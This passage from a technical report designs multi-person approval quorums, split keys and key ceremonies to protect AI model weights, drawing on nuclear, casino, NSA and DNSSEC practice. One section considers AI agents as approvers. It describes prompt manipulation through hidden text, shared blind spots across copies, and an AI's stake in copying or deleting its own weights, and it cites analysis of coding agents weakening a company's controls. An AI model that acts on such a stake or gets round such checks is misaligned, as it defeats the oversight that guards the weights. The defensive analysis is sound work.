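Here $\binom{n}{i}$ is the number of ways to pick $i$ people out of $n$. If each approver is reachable in time with probability $r$, again independently, the chance that fewer than $k$ can be reached is

$$P_{\text{stuck}} = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{i}\, r^{i} (1-r)^{n-i}$$

This example assumes that each approver has a 1 percent chance of being compromised and an 80 percent chance of being reachable. Neither number comes from data. For a 2-of-5 quorum, the chance that no approver is compromised is $0.99^5$, or 95.099 percent. The chance that exactly one is compromised is $5 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^4$, or 4.803 percent. The chance that two or more are compromised is therefore about 0.098 percent.

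| Quorum (illustrative) | Chance that k approvers are compromised | Chance of reaching k approvers |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 1% | 80% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.01% | 64% |
| 2-of-5 | 0.098% | 99.3% |
| 3-of-7 | 0.0034% | 99.5% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0000002% | 85.2% |

With a 2-of-2 quorum, more than a third of honest requests get stuck. A 2-of-5 quorum nearly eliminates that problem but makes compromise about ten times likelier, because an attacker can target any two of five people. A 3-of-7 quorum blocks fewer honest requests and is less likely to be compromised than either, but it requires finding seven suitable people. The custodians of the internet's root key use 3-of-7 for routine signing and 5-of-7 for recovering a backup.

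The formulas also show why the requester's approval shouldn't count toward the quorum. Suppose the thief is one of the five approvers in a 2-of-5 quorum and makes the request herself. If her approval counts, she needs one compromised colleague among the other four, and the chance of that is 3.9 percent. If it doesn't count, she needs two, and the chance falls to 0.06 percent.

Requiring a particular person's approval makes requests more likely to stall. If the executive in a 3-of-7 quorum must be the chief information security officer, nobody can complete a request while that officer is unreachable, so the chance of completing one drops from 99.5 percent to just under 80. If a deputy can approve instead, the chance that at least one of the two is available rises to 96 percent.

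Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, turned the same trade-off into a single cost to minimize. The owner of a wallet worth $V$ chooses the fraction $\tau = m/n$ of signatures needed to spend from it. The owner can muster enough signatures with probability $p(\tau)$ and an attacker can with probability $q(\tau)$ (this $p$ is the owner's chance of success, unlike the $p$ above). If both can, a coin flip decides who gets the money, and if the owner cannot, it is gone either way. The expected loss is

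$$\frac{V}{2}\,p(\tau)\,q(\tau) + V\,(1-p(\tau))$$

Ray and Saraswathi let both the owner's chance, $p = 1 - \frac{a}{2}\tau^2$, and the attacker's chance, $q = 1 - \frac{b}{2}\tau^2$, fall as the threshold rises. If the attacker's chance falls faster ($b > a$), the best threshold is $\tau^* = \sqrt{(b-a)/(ab)}$. In one of their illustrations, $a = 1$ and $b = 2.5$, which gives about 0.77, or roughly 3-of-4. They also find that better protection of each key should lead the owner to raise the threshold rather than lower it, because the extra protection reduces the drawbacks of a high threshold relative to what it prevents.

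Their optimum does not carry over to weights, though the reasoning is useful. 

Two of its assumptions fit this use badly. Ray and Saraswathi treat 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as equivalent because the fraction is the same, and leave the difference to future research. Under the illustrative numbers above, both quorums are reachable about 90 percent of the time, but the chance of compromise is 0.03 percent for 2-of-3 and 0.000015 percent for 4-of-6. They also treat locking out the owner as a total loss, but a developer that can't assemble a quorum for an export can usually wait until the next working day.

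### When one cause compromises everyone

Both binomial formulas assume independence, but real attackers try hard to defeat several people with a single plan, as happened in two robberies. In 1983, robbers at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport faced a vault that took two guards to open, each with a key and part of the combination. Pedersen recounts that an employee working with the robbers had told them which two guards to look for. The robbers poured liquid accelerant over both guards and threatened their lives, and both gave in. In Belfast in 2004, a gang took hostages from the households of two Northern Bank officials who held vault keys, and forced the officials to help empty the vault.

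The same thing can happen to approvers of weight exports without any violence. They may all log in through the same identity provider, approve requests in the same app, report to the same manager, or read the same misleading description of what the export is for.

If there is a 0.1 percent chance that one cause compromises every approver at once, the total risk is $c + (1-c)\,P_{\text{compromised}}$, where $c = 0.001$.

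| Quorum (illustrative) | Independent compromises only | With a 0.1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 0.01% | 0.110% |
| 2-of-5 | 0.098% | 0.198% |
| 3-of-7 | 0.0034% | 0.103% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0000002% | 0.100% |

The risk for 3-of-7 rises about thirtyfold, and most of its advantage over 2-of-2 disappears. Moving from 3-of-7 to 5-of-7 would now cut the risk by only about 3 percent and leave roughly one request in seven stuck. Halving the probability of the shared cause to 0.05 percent would cut the risk by nearly half. Once a quorum is moderately large, making the approvers more independent helps more than requiring more of them.

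Making approvers independent of each other costs money and is less convenient. They can work in different departments and offices, under different managers, with devices from different makers. NIST has a control called heterogeneity for this kind of variety in equipment, and Thiergart and colleagues apply it to the links between SL5 sites, where data must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers. NIST warns that variety adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes. Two approval systems may therefore be worse than one good one if nobody fully understands them.

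Shared causes also affect availability. If the login system is down 1 percent of the time, a quorum that depends on it can be reached at most 99 percent of the time, however many approvers are on the list.

### Export and deletion

An export quorum has to prevent theft, and a deletion quorum has to prevent sabotage and administrators' careless mistakes. Wrongly refusing an export causes some delay, but wrongly refusing a deletion can be more serious. For instance, if a copy is on a badly protected server, every extra day gives someone another chance to steal it. The sample table therefore requires one approver to delete a spare copy and three to create a copy outside the approved sites.

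The balance reverses for the last copy, where the two goals can conflict. Splitting the decryption key among several custodians makes export harder, but lost shares can then make the model unrecoverable, as under SL5's ban on spare keys. Security Alliance's rules advise against n-of-n schemes because losing a single key locks everyone out permanently. If each custodian has a 5 percent chance of losing a share (another illustrative figure), a 5-of-5 key has a 23 percent chance of becoming useless. For a 3-of-7 key, which works until five shares are lost, the chance is about 0.0006 percent.

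### Vetoes and delays

Adding an approver helps only if that person is independent and pays attention. When neither is likely, a veto may do more good. Under a veto rule the system announces the request to a wider group, waits, and cancels it if anyone in the group objects. An attacker who needs approvals can pick the three people easiest to fool, but to get past a veto he has to keep everyone in the group quiet. Suppose ten people see the notice and each has a 30 percent chance of spotting that something is wrong. The chance that all ten miss it is $0.7^{10}$, or under 3 percent, even though none of them is a reliable checker. (The same caveat about shared causes applies, since all ten are reading the same notice.)

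A veto is only useful if the operation is delayed long enough for someone to use it. Security Alliance's *Multisig Security Framework* recommends time locks for sensitive operations, so that a transaction runs in stages instead of immediately. RAND's 24-hour wait at SL4 for changes to access-control code works the same way. Delay suits deletion particularly well. The system can make the weights inaccessible on the first day and erase them on the thirtieth. The only drawbacks are the extra month of storage and the risk that a thief might find the weights during that time. For an export, the delay has to come before the copy leaves, because a veto afterwards has no effect.

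A veto can let one hostile or stubborn person block any request, including one to remove an exposed copy. A veto should therefore send the request to a larger quorum instead of permanently rejecting it. Protective actions such as cutting a network link should be exempt from both vetoes and delays. The developer also needs emergency access for the rare export that can't wait.

The threshold can also change over time. Ray and Saraswathi found that the best scheme for a wallet usually starts with a high threshold and lowers it after a time lock, since owners lose keys over the years. If the attacker's chances grow much faster than the owner's decline, the threshold should rise instead. A falling threshold makes sense for a recovery key that might otherwise become useless, but not for exports, because a thief could wait until fewer approvals were needed.

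## Choosing approvers and what they must check

An approver who doesn't understand a request, or is afraid to refuse it, adds no protection to a quorum. The U.S. rules for handling nuclear weapons address this problem in unusual detail, and many of their requirements would also suit people who approve exports of model weights.

### The nuclear two-person concept

Around nuclear weapons, the U.S. Air Force sets up no-lone zones, areas that nobody may enter without a second authorized person. According to Pedersen, each of the two must:

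- have certification under the Personnel Reliability Program;
- know the safety and security tasks involved;
- be able to detect an incorrect or unlawful act quickly;
- have completed the Air Force's training in nuclear safety and security;
- have an assignment to do the work.

A 1979 report for a Navy weapons center listed the two-man rule without requiring the ability to detect wrong acts, and Pedersen considers the addition of that requirement a major development. A guard who doesn't know which part a technician should be touching can stand beside her and notice nothing wrong. The Department of Defense handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* likewise requires both people to know the task well enough to spot incorrect or unauthorized actions.

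The two-person rule covers honest mistakes as well as sabotage. Wellerstein (2018), in *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, notes that the Air Force lets people break it when an emergency immediately threatens personnel or the security of a weapon, but doesn't count war exercises as emergencies. By the same standard, a product deadline would not justify one person exporting weights alone.

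System design helps enforce the rule. According to Wellerstein's *Two-man rule* (2018), the two launch switches in Titan II missile silos were too far apart for one person to turn both keys at once. Microsoft's *Why administrative passwords will never be like nuclear missile launchers* explains that two password boxes on one login screen are no substitute for this separation, because anyone who knows both passwords can type both, and one person can just as easily insert two smartcards. Each approver of an export therefore needs a separate device and a separate login, and nobody else should be able to reset either one alone.

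Before anyone starts nuclear duties, the military or the Department of Energy investigates the person's background and grants a security clearance, evaluates medical fitness, reads the personnel file, verifies professional qualifications and holds an interview. A certifying official then decides whether to approve the person. Evaluation continues as long as the person holds the job, and anyone who no longer meets the standard loses the job.

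The program also covers people who only control access to weapons, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014). The equivalent at an AI company would be the administrators of the approval system, who may never access the weights themselves but could let someone else do so.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) bars people with "Sigma 14" access from two-person teams that could get to a weapon. Sigma 14 is information about how someone could deliberately cause an unauthorized nuclear detonation, including ways to bypass the safeguards. An AI company could apply the same principle to the engineers who built its approval software and the testers who try to break it. They know best how to get around the quorum, so they shouldn't serve on it.

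All of these are rules, and they don't show how often a second person actually notices something wrong.

### Permissive action links

Two people who meet every condition can still agree to misuse a weapon, and a gang that steals one can ignore the rules altogether. The permissive action link (PAL) deals with both cases. It is a device that prevents a nuclear weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy issued a memorandum on PALs for weapons assigned to NATO. Pedersen reproduces the four aims that Jerome Wiesner, who chaired the President's Science Advisory Committee, set out in an attachment:

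- safeguard weapons against "an individual psychotic";
- meet the legal and political requirements of U.S. control;
- prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat;
- make weapons unusable if an organized group or a foreign power seizes them.

A second person in the room helps with the first aim. The last two need a lock whose code the crew must get from somewhere else, because everyone near the weapon may be working together. A developer can do the same by storing encrypted weights in a data center whose staff cannot decrypt them, so that even a whole night shift acting together could not get usable weights.

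The codes needed protection from the people who set them. According to a 1973 Sandia report that Pedersen cites, one man set half of a new code and another set the other half. On one five-digit lock, both men could see the middle digit, so each knew three digits. Either man therefore had 100 combinations left to try instead of 100,000, which is little protection unless something limits the number of attempts.

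The Department of Defense's manual claims only that permissive action links (PALs) and similar devices "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts. A thief with enough time and skill might eventually get past one, so the military also relies on guards who can recover a stolen nuclear weapon. Copied weights can't be recovered, so a lock on them has to hold for as long as the model is worth stealing.

### When the chief executive gives the order

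Under the directive that bars Sigma 14 holders from two-person teams, the President is the sole authority for using nuclear weapons, and the two-person concept does not apply to that decision. The people below him handle the weapons in pairs and confirm that an order is genuine, but they don't vote on whether it is wise.

Pedersen summarizes a 1987 Brookings Institution study of how missile submarine crews handled launch orders when their weapons had no permissive action links (PALs). The whole crew heard an announcement that a launch order had arrived. Two teams of officers then verified it, and neither team could include the commanding officer, the weapons officers or the navigator. Crew members with no part in the launch sequence held the launch keys until the order was verified.

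If a chief executive can order both approvers to sign, a company with a two-person rule has in effect a one-person rule. Anyone who deceives, threatens or impersonates the chief executive can then get the weights. The chief executive can reasonably decide whether an export should happen at all, because somebody has to be answerable for the company's decisions and an approver two levels down shouldn't be able to block its strategy. But that authority doesn't justify skipping the check on which files are leaving and where they are going. The usual argument for letting one person order a nuclear launch is that it may have to happen within minutes, which isn't true of an export.

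A company can let the chief executive decide whether a partner should receive a model, and have the approvers decide whether the request is genuine, accurate and within the rules. Only the board can overrule a refusal. This works only if at least one approver is someone the chief executive cannot dismiss, such as a security officer appointed by the board, and if the chief executive cannot change the approver list alone. A founder who controls the board can still get around these rules, though it would take longer and more people would hear about it.

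A senior person can also use their rank to remove the second person. Pedersen recounts that before EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed in 1999, a pilot apparently waited for a senior colleague to leave the cockpit, then ordered a younger first officer out. If an executive tells an approver to step aside, that should be a reason to stop the request.

### Different bosses, enough knowledge

Pedersen draws on a 2013 study by Matthew Bunn and Kathryn Glynn, which found that casinos required two people from different departments to agree before anyone entered the vault, moved cash or chips, or signed off a count. The people watching a count were often a cashier and a member of the state's gaming commission. A casino manager who wanted to hide a shortfall could put pressure on the cashier but had no authority over the commission member.

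NATO's arrangements separate custody from use in a similar way. According to the manual, a U.S. unit keeps custody of the weapons meant for allied forces and hands them over to the allied unit only after receiving a valid order.

The drawback is that approvers from other departments may know less about the work. Anyone can count chips, but a company lawyer probably can't tell whether a storage address belongs to the company or to an engineer's private account. The lawyer's approval would not count under the nuclear standard. A sensible combination for the 3-of-7 export quorum in the sample table is an infrastructure engineer and a security engineer who report to different managers, plus an executive who confirms that the company wants the export. The executive's approval shouldn't replace either engineer's.

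NIST suggests rotation as a defense against collusion. According to Pedersen, the International Atomic Energy Agency also recommends that members of two-person teams switch with each other to reduce complacency. A software system can go further and draw the approvers at random. Suppose a thief has won over two people in a pool of seven, and the operation needs two approvals. If she can choose whom to ask, she succeeds every time. If the system draws two of the seven at random, there are 21 possible pairs, so the chance that it draws her two is under 5 percent.

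Random selection will sometimes pick an approver who can't be reached. With the 80 percent reachability assumed earlier, this would happen in more than a third of draws, and the system would have to draw again. Each redraw gives the thief another chance to get her pair, and after ten draws she would have found it about 39 percent of the time. The system should therefore limit redraws, and someone should investigate a requester who keeps cancelling and resubmitting.

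Screening helps, but it misses some people who later do harm. Lufthansa had recorded the Germanwings co-pilot Andreas Lubitz as "100 percent fit" for duty before he deliberately crashed an airliner in 2015. In 2007 a security technician who had passed a California casino's checks robbed its vault of more than $1 million at gunpoint. He had financial problems, which credit checks are meant to reveal. Yet in 2010 an executive of the credit bureau TransUnion told Oregon legislators that the company had no research showing a statistical link between credit reports and the likelihood of fraud.

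Bunn and Glynn found that security managers at drug manufacturers screened new staff, then trusted that licensed pharmacists would never risk their licenses. An AI company could easily make the same mistake with a famous researcher. It should therefore repeat its checks, as the nuclear programs do, although employment law may prevent it from copying their medical evaluations.

### What a request must show

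An approver can detect a wrong export only if the request contains enough information to check it. The fields below are a suggested minimum for a request to copy weights.

| Field | What the request shows | What the approver checks |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Every file, with its size and hash, and the number of copies | The hashes match the company's registry entry for the named model |
| Destination | The exact machine or storage account, its owner and its security level | It is an approved site, and someone other than the requester confirms the address |
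| Purpose | The project, and the person who needs the copy | That person confirms the need, and limited access to an existing copy would not be enough |
| Duration | When the approval lapses, and when someone must delete the copy | The dates fit the purpose, and a named person is responsible for deletion |
| Access | Every person and program that will be able to read the copy | The list includes the destination's administrators and nobody who doesn't need access |

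A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. A SHA-256 hash, a common type, is 256 bits long whatever the file's size. Changing even one weight almost certainly changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. The approver can therefore compare a line of characters instead of two terabytes of data.

Approvers can't tell from a hash alone which model a file contains. A thief could ask to export a small test model, attach the hashes of the flagship model, and count on nobody looking them up. The company needs a registry that links hashes to models and that requesters can't edit. The approval system should also calculate the hashes itself from the stored files, because a requester could supply false ones.

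"Access" is the field people are most likely to fill in carelessly. A request may name three researchers at a partner company but leave out the partner's storage administrators, its backup contractor and a monitoring program that can read every disk, even though each of them could copy the model.

Each approval should cover only the exact details of the request. If the requester changes the destination or adds a file, all the approvals lapse. The system must show each approver the same request that it will carry out, since a falsified screen would mislead even a careful approver.

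### Whether a second person catches errors

*Two-Person Control Administration*, by Potter, Bellovin and Nieh, describes ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice"), an experimental system that makes two administrators carry out each change independently, so it doesn't rely on the second person paying attention to the first person's work. ISE-T compares the files each administrator changed and checks whether the results are equivalent, even if they differ in some details.

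The researchers gave eleven tasks to nine experienced computer users with varying experience of system administration. Ten tasks were routine, such as installing a program or changing the machine's name, and the eleventh was to plant a back door. The researchers recorded which files each user changed, then compared the users with one another.

The paper classed the results of eight of the ten routine tasks as equivalent. The other two produced unwanted mismatches. Installing a secure login service generated a random key on each clone, so the results could never match. When asked to enable a network service, some users enabled it for two protocols and some for only one, and some added a comment to the file. The paper also mentions differences within the eight equivalent tasks. Users removed one program in different ways, and one user scheduled a daily job differently from the rest.

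The perfect score against back doors is less impressive than it seems, because in real use an honest second administrator would not plant one, so a mismatch would be certain. The experiment is more useful as a measure of false alarms, which affected at least two of the ten routine tasks. It did not test the usual arrangement, in which one person proposes a change and another approves it.

Having two people enter the same request separately suits exports well because there is usually only one correct set of details. Both could work from the same project ticket to enter the model, destination, expiry date and access list, and the system could reject the export if their entries differed. This would catch a mistyped address or a file that one person slipped in. It doubles the work, but the company might export weights only a few times a year. If the ticket were false, both people would enter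 the same bad export.

Potter and colleagues acknowledge that full duplication is too expensive for many commercial sites. Their cheaper alternative lets one administrator act immediately and records every change for a later audit. Each record includes a ticket number so that the auditor can compare what happened with what should have happened. A developer could use this for routine work inside the protected environment, but it would be useless for an export because the audit would happen after the weights had left.

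Ordinary approval depends much more on the reviewer. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how AI coding agents might weaken the controls at a generic frontier AI company. Carlucci and colleagues argue that a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation before or alongside its code tends to confirm the stated intention instead of judging the code independently, even if the reviewer is careful and has plenty of time.

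The same could happen with an export. "Copy needed for Thursday's safety evaluation" sounds reasonable, and an approver who reads it first will look at the destination with that in mind. An approval screen should therefore show the requester's explanation only after the approver has checked the files, destination and access list.

Reviewers become fatigued when they have too much to review. Carlucci and colleagues describe how an agent can produce more and more code while the time available to review it stays the same. Meanwhile, the company grants exceptions and removes alerts that have never caught anything. Each change is reasonable on its own, but they all respond to the same pressure, so several controls weaken at once. Carlucci and colleagues reasoned from public documents and did not observe reviewers, so this mechanism is plausible but still needs to be measured.

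A developer can do some of that measuring itself by occasionally sending approvers a fake request with a planted fault, such as a wrong hash. A short run of successes doesn't prove much, because an approver who misses 14 percent of bad requests still has about a 5 percent chance of catching 20 in a row. The developer would need to pool results from many approvers over months. The system must also ensure that approving a test request can't release real weights.

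### Objections from pilots and biologists

Lubitz crashed the Germanwings airliner after the captain left the cockpit and could not get back in. Within days, Canada ordered airlines to keep two people in the cockpit, and the United States followed. European regulators recommended the same, but the European Cockpit Association, which represents 38,000 pilots, objected that the rule would let in people who couldn't fly and might not have passed background checks as strict as those for pilots. In a survey by Europe's aviation regulator, where 86 percent of respondents were pilots, many thought the rule "introduces more risks than it mitigates". In late 2016 the regulator proposed letting each airline decide whether to keep the rule, with psychological assessment for pilots before they started flying.

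Pedersen replies that assessment alone leaves a gap, and Lubitz's fitness record supports him. A flight attendant also doesn't need to know how to fly to open a door for the captain. The pilots' first worry applies less to model weights, because an approver can check a request without being able to read the files. Their second worry applies fully, because a poorly screened approver gives an attacker another person to recruit.

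Biologists objected to two-person rules on practical grounds and because the rules implied distrust. A 2009 Defense Science Board task force reported that such a rule in laboratories handling dangerous pathogens was considered onerous and costly, exposed a second person to danger, and hurt morale by treating everyone "as a suspect". The task force thought video monitoring might deter and detect misuse better, but it still listed the rule as a potential improvement against insiders. Army researchers also said that many laboratories were too small for extra people. The U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity repeatedly declined to recommend requiring the rule, even after the FBI had identified an Army researcher as its suspect in the 2001 anthrax mailings, which killed five people.

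The physical objections mostly disappear when approvers work remotely. For weights, video would be a poor replacement for approval because, like a log, it mostly helps after the theft. Morale is a harder problem, since researchers who have to ask permission for everyday experiments will resent it and may look for ways around it. This is another reason to reserve approvals for the few operations that need them.

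### The NSA's rule after 2013

After the contractor Edward Snowden leaked secret documents from the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA), the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that about 1,000 system administrators had similar authority in certain sections (The Washington Times, 2013). Most of them were contractors.

Alexander responded with a two-man rule. An administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and only a two-man team could enter the locked server rooms. Schneier, in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, described the rule as coming too late. Alexander said extending it to about 15,000 sites would take time.

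Five years after the Snowden leaks, the NSA's inspector general found that the agency had not properly implemented two-person access controls in its data centers and equipment rooms, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). The recommendation was still open a year later, according to Nextgov's *NSA Isn’t Always Following Its Own Cybersecurity Policies, Watchdog Says* (2019).

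The audits show that an agency with a strong motive, a large budget and a director's public promise could not fully install two-person control in five years. They don't show that the control fails where an organization actually uses it. An AI company has an easier task if it keeps its weights in a few places, but it should still have someone outside the security team test whether the rule works at every one of them, because an announcement by the chief executive is weak evidence that it does.

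### AI systems as requesters and approvers

AI agents already run commands inside AI companies. The baseline Carlucci and colleagues assembled from public sources assumes that a person usually has to approve any command outside a permitted list. An agent that manages servers might have a good reason to request a copy of some weights, and letting it ask does no harm. It should ask under its own identity, with a named employee responsible for it. That employee counts as the requester and cannot approve the request. Otherwise, an engineer could have her agent request the weights and then approve the request herself, even though the log would show two parties.

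Letting an AI system give one of the required approvals is much riskier. Whoever controls its instructions and settings also controls its decision, so the approval may in effect be an administrator's. Text hidden in a request may manipulate the system. It may also have a stake in the outcome if the request is to copy, alter or delete its own weights. Even a well-behaved model can suddenly change when the company upgrades it, and Carlucci and colleagues point out that controls tuned to the old model may not suit the new one.

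Using two copies of one model doesn't help much, because both have the same weights and therefore the same blind spots. Suppose that an attacker picks a trick at random, and that the model approves the resulting bad request with probability $q$, which varies from trick to trick. The chance that two copies both approve is

$$E[q^2] = (E[q])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(q)$$

where $E$ is the average over all the tricks and $\mathrm{Var}$ measures how much $q$ varies. If every trick works 10 percent of the time, the variance is zero and both copies approve only 1 percent of bad requests. If one trick in ten always works and the rest never do, the average is still 10 percent, but now both copies approve 10 percent of bad requests and the second copy adds no protection. Real models probably fall between these extremes. An attacker who can practice on the same model would choose the tricks that always work.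 Models from different developers should share fewer weaknesses, though they may still have some in common because they learn from similar text.

If the requester uses a model to write the justification and both approvers use the same model to summarize it, one misleading description may get past all three people. Approvers should check the files, destination and access list themselves.

AI systems are still useful for tedious checks. A model can compare every access list with the staff directory at any hour and flag a destination the company has never used. The safest arrangement is to let the model pause a request and call in more people, but never to count its approval toward the quorum.

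## Enforcing a quorum with split keys and key ceremonies

An approver's refusal has no effect if someone can run the operation anyway. Suppose a developer records approvals in a ticketing system and keeps the weights in ordinary files. A storage administrator can copy the files without opening a ticket, and so can a thief who steals a disk. Encryption makes the files useless to both of them without a key, and the developer can arrange for the key to work only when a quorum agrees.

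### Wrapping the key

The developer first encrypts the weights with a data key, a random number that is usually 256 bits (32 bytes) long. Staff can store and back up the resulting two terabytes of ciphertext with much less risk, because the secret they need to protect is now the short data key. The developer then encrypts the data key with a second key, the wrapping key, and stores the wrapped data key next to the ciphertext. The wrapping key stays inside a hardware security module (HSM).

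Opening the weights takes four steps:

1. A server sends the wrapped data key to the HSM.
2. The HSM checks that a quorum has approved the request.
3. The HSM unwraps the data key and sends it to the server over an encrypted connection.
4. The server decrypts the weights.

The weights never pass through the HSM, which is far too small and slow to handle them. Each copy can have its own data key, so approval to open one copy doesn't open the others. If the developer replaces the wrapping key, it only has to rewrap a few short data keys. But someone who has kept an old data key can still read any ciphertext made with it, even after the rewrap.

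Cloud providers sell key services that carry out the middle two steps. Destroying every copy of a data key is one way to delete the weights. For the quorum check in step 2, the developer can split the key into shares, have the approvers compute with shares that they never combine, or have the HSM count smartcards.

### Shamir's secret sharing

Shamir's 1979 method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point doesn't. To share the secret 42 among three people so that any two can recover it, a dealer picks a random slope, in this case 15, and uses the line

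$$f(x) = 42 + 15x \pmod{97}$$

"Mod 97" means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. The secret is the value of the line at $x = 0$. The three people receive the line's values at $x = 1$, $2$ and $3$, which are 57, 72 and 87.

If the first and third holders meet, they can calculate the slope and follow the line back to zero:

$$\frac{87-57}{3-1} = 15, \qquad 57 - 15 = 42$$

The first holder learns nothing about the secret from her share alone, because each of the 97 possible secrets fits exactly one slope and the dealer chose the slope at random. Her share of 57 could come from a secret of 50 and a slope of 7, or from a secret of 90 and a slope of 64, since 90 + 64 = 154, which leaves 57 after division by 97. Taking remainders is essential because, with ordinary whole numbers, the second holder would know that 72 is the secret plus twice the slope, so the secret must be even.

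A quorum of $k$ people needs a curve with $k-1$ random coefficients instead of a line, so a 5-of-7 scheme uses a polynomial of degree four. Real systems replace 97 with a number large enough to make guessing infeasible.

The basic scheme can't detect a false share. If the third holder reports 88 instead of 87, the calculation gives 90, and the error goes unnoticed until the key fails to decrypt. If the first holder has read her share aloud, the third holder can combine it with his real share and recover 42 by himself. The holders should therefore enter their shares into a device that keeps them secret. Whoever controls that device can still keep a copy of the assembled key, and so can whoever controlled the machine that created and split it.

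### Never assembling the key

Threshold cryptography avoids this problem because the holders use the key without ever putting it together. In one family of encryption schemes, unwrapping a data key requires raising a number $c$, stored next to the wrapped key, to the power of the secret. The first holder multiplies her share, 57, by 50 and keeps the remainder, 37. The third multiplies his share, 87, by 48 and gets 5. The multipliers 50 and 48 are public and depend only on which holders take part. She then publishes $c^{37}$, he publishes $c^{5}$, and anyone can multiply the two:

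$$c^{37} \times c^{5} = c^{42}$$

This works in number systems where the powers of $c$ repeat every 97 steps. With numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover 37 from $c^{37}$. The two holders have therefore used the secret 42 without either of them, or any machine, holding it. Related methods let a group create a key jointly, so they don't have to trust a dealer.

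With a split key, a thief has to break into several devices instead of one. This helps less for weights than for signing, where the quorum's output is a signature that anyone may see. When a quorum unwraps a data key, the server that receives the key can open the weights.

An HSM that counts smartcards is simpler, but it holds the whole key, so a serious flaw in the device could expose it. The HSM uses the key once enough cards have been inserted, even if one person inserted them all.

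| Method | Where the whole key exists | What a thief needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shamir's scheme | On the machine that combines the shares | $k$ shares, or control of that machine |
| Threshold cryptography | Nowhere, if the holders created it jointly | $k$ shares from separate devices |
| HSM with smartcards | Inside the HSM | $k$ cards and access to the HSM, or a way to break into it |

### A key ceremony for the internet

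The custodians of the internet's root key use smartcards for routine work and Shamir-style shares for their backups. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into numeric addresses. Its security extension, DNSSEC, adds digital signatures that let computers detect forged answers. The signatures form a chain that starts with the root key signing key.

CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that two organizations share the work of signing the root zone, the directory at the top of the domain name system. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, operates the key signing key, which is used infrequently and only to sign other keys. The company Verisign operates the zone signing key, which signs all other data in the zone whenever it changes.

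IANA, the part of ICANN responsible for the root key, usually holds four ceremonies a year, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. Each normally produces three months of signatures. The ceremonies take place at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides access among these people:

| Role | What the person holds | Restriction |
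|---|---|---|
| Ceremony Administrator | A guard key that fits every deposit box at the site | Enters the ceremony room only with an Internal Witness |
| Internal Witness | No keys; attests that everyone followed the procedure | Can't enter the ceremony room alone |
| Safe Security Controller 1 | The combination of the safe containing the HSMs | Can't also be Controller 2 |
| Safe Security Controller 2 | The combination of the safe containing the deposit boxes | Can't also be Controller 1 |
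| Crypto Officer (seven per site) | The key to one deposit box with a smartcard inside | Has no affiliation with ICANN or Verisign and always has an escort |
| System Administrator | The codes for programming the door and alarm systems | Enters the ceremony room only with an Internal Witness |

A signing ceremony requires at least nine people: one administrator, two witnesses, one controller for each safe, three Crypto Officers and a System Administrator. It goes roughly as follows:

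1. Before the ceremony, staff write a script. They also contact Verisign through a separate channel, such as the phone, to confirm the hash of the file containing its request.
2. The administrator and a witness enter the ceremony room together. At least two authorized people must be there for as long as it is occupied.
3. The controllers open the safes. The administrator's guard key and an officer's own key together open each deposit box, much as in a bank vault.
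4. The participants take the HSM and smartcards out of numbered tamper-evident bags, which should show whether anyone has opened them since the last ceremony.
5. Three officers' cards go into the HSM one at a time, which activates it. The officers must stay while it is active.
6. The administrator loads Verisign's request. Either a Verisign representative known to the participants reads out the hash, or software checks the proof linking the request to the previous one.
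7. The HSM signs the keys. The administrator saves the signatures and deactivates it.
8. The participants seal the equipment and cards in signed bags and return them to the safes before anyone leaves.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the PIN on every card to be 11223344. Because the PIN is not secret, a card's security depends entirely on who can physically get to it, and so on the boxes, safes and rooms where the cards are kept.

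IANA streams its ceremonies online. Its page *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) provides the script, an annotated copy, footage from three audit cameras, the signing computer's operating system and the logs. An outside firm also audits the process and had given a clean opinion every year since 2010, according to *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (Davies, 2020). Kim Davies heads IANA and so is not a neutral source, but anyone can check the footage against the script.

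### Three officers, five shareholders

Each site has two HSMs and an encrypted backup of their contents. Any three of the site's seven Crypto Officers can activate an HSM there. Another seven volunteers, the Recovery Key Share Holders, hold shares of the key that decrypts the backups, and five of them must cooperate to restore that key.

The policy sets these numbers without explaining them. At a workshop recorded in ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021), Steve Crocker, a former chair of ICANN's board, offered the common-sense explanation that such thresholds balance the risk of conspiracy against the risk that nobody can use the system. The difference between three and five makes sense on this view. Officers have to travel to ceremonies every few months, so a high threshold would often cause delays. Their cards also only let people use the root key inside a guarded room.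 The recovery shares are needed only after a disaster, and anyone who had five of them and a copy of the backup could rebuild the root key somewhere else. (Davies told the same workshop that four shares were enough, but IANA's written policy requires five.)

A higher threshold leaves less room for lost shares. A 5-of-7 key becomes unrecoverable once three shares are lost, whereas a 3-of-7 key can still be recovered after four are lost.

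One share was nearly lost in 2021, when the security researcher Dan Kaminsky died. He had kept its location secret, as he was supposed to, so neither IANA nor his family knew where it was. Davies told the workshop that the family and IANA narrowed it down to a bank in New York. After months of probate, the family flew there and had the deposit box drilled. The share was still in the tamper-evident bag IANA had issued in 2010. Under IANA's 2022 procedure, each shareholder should name an emergency contact.

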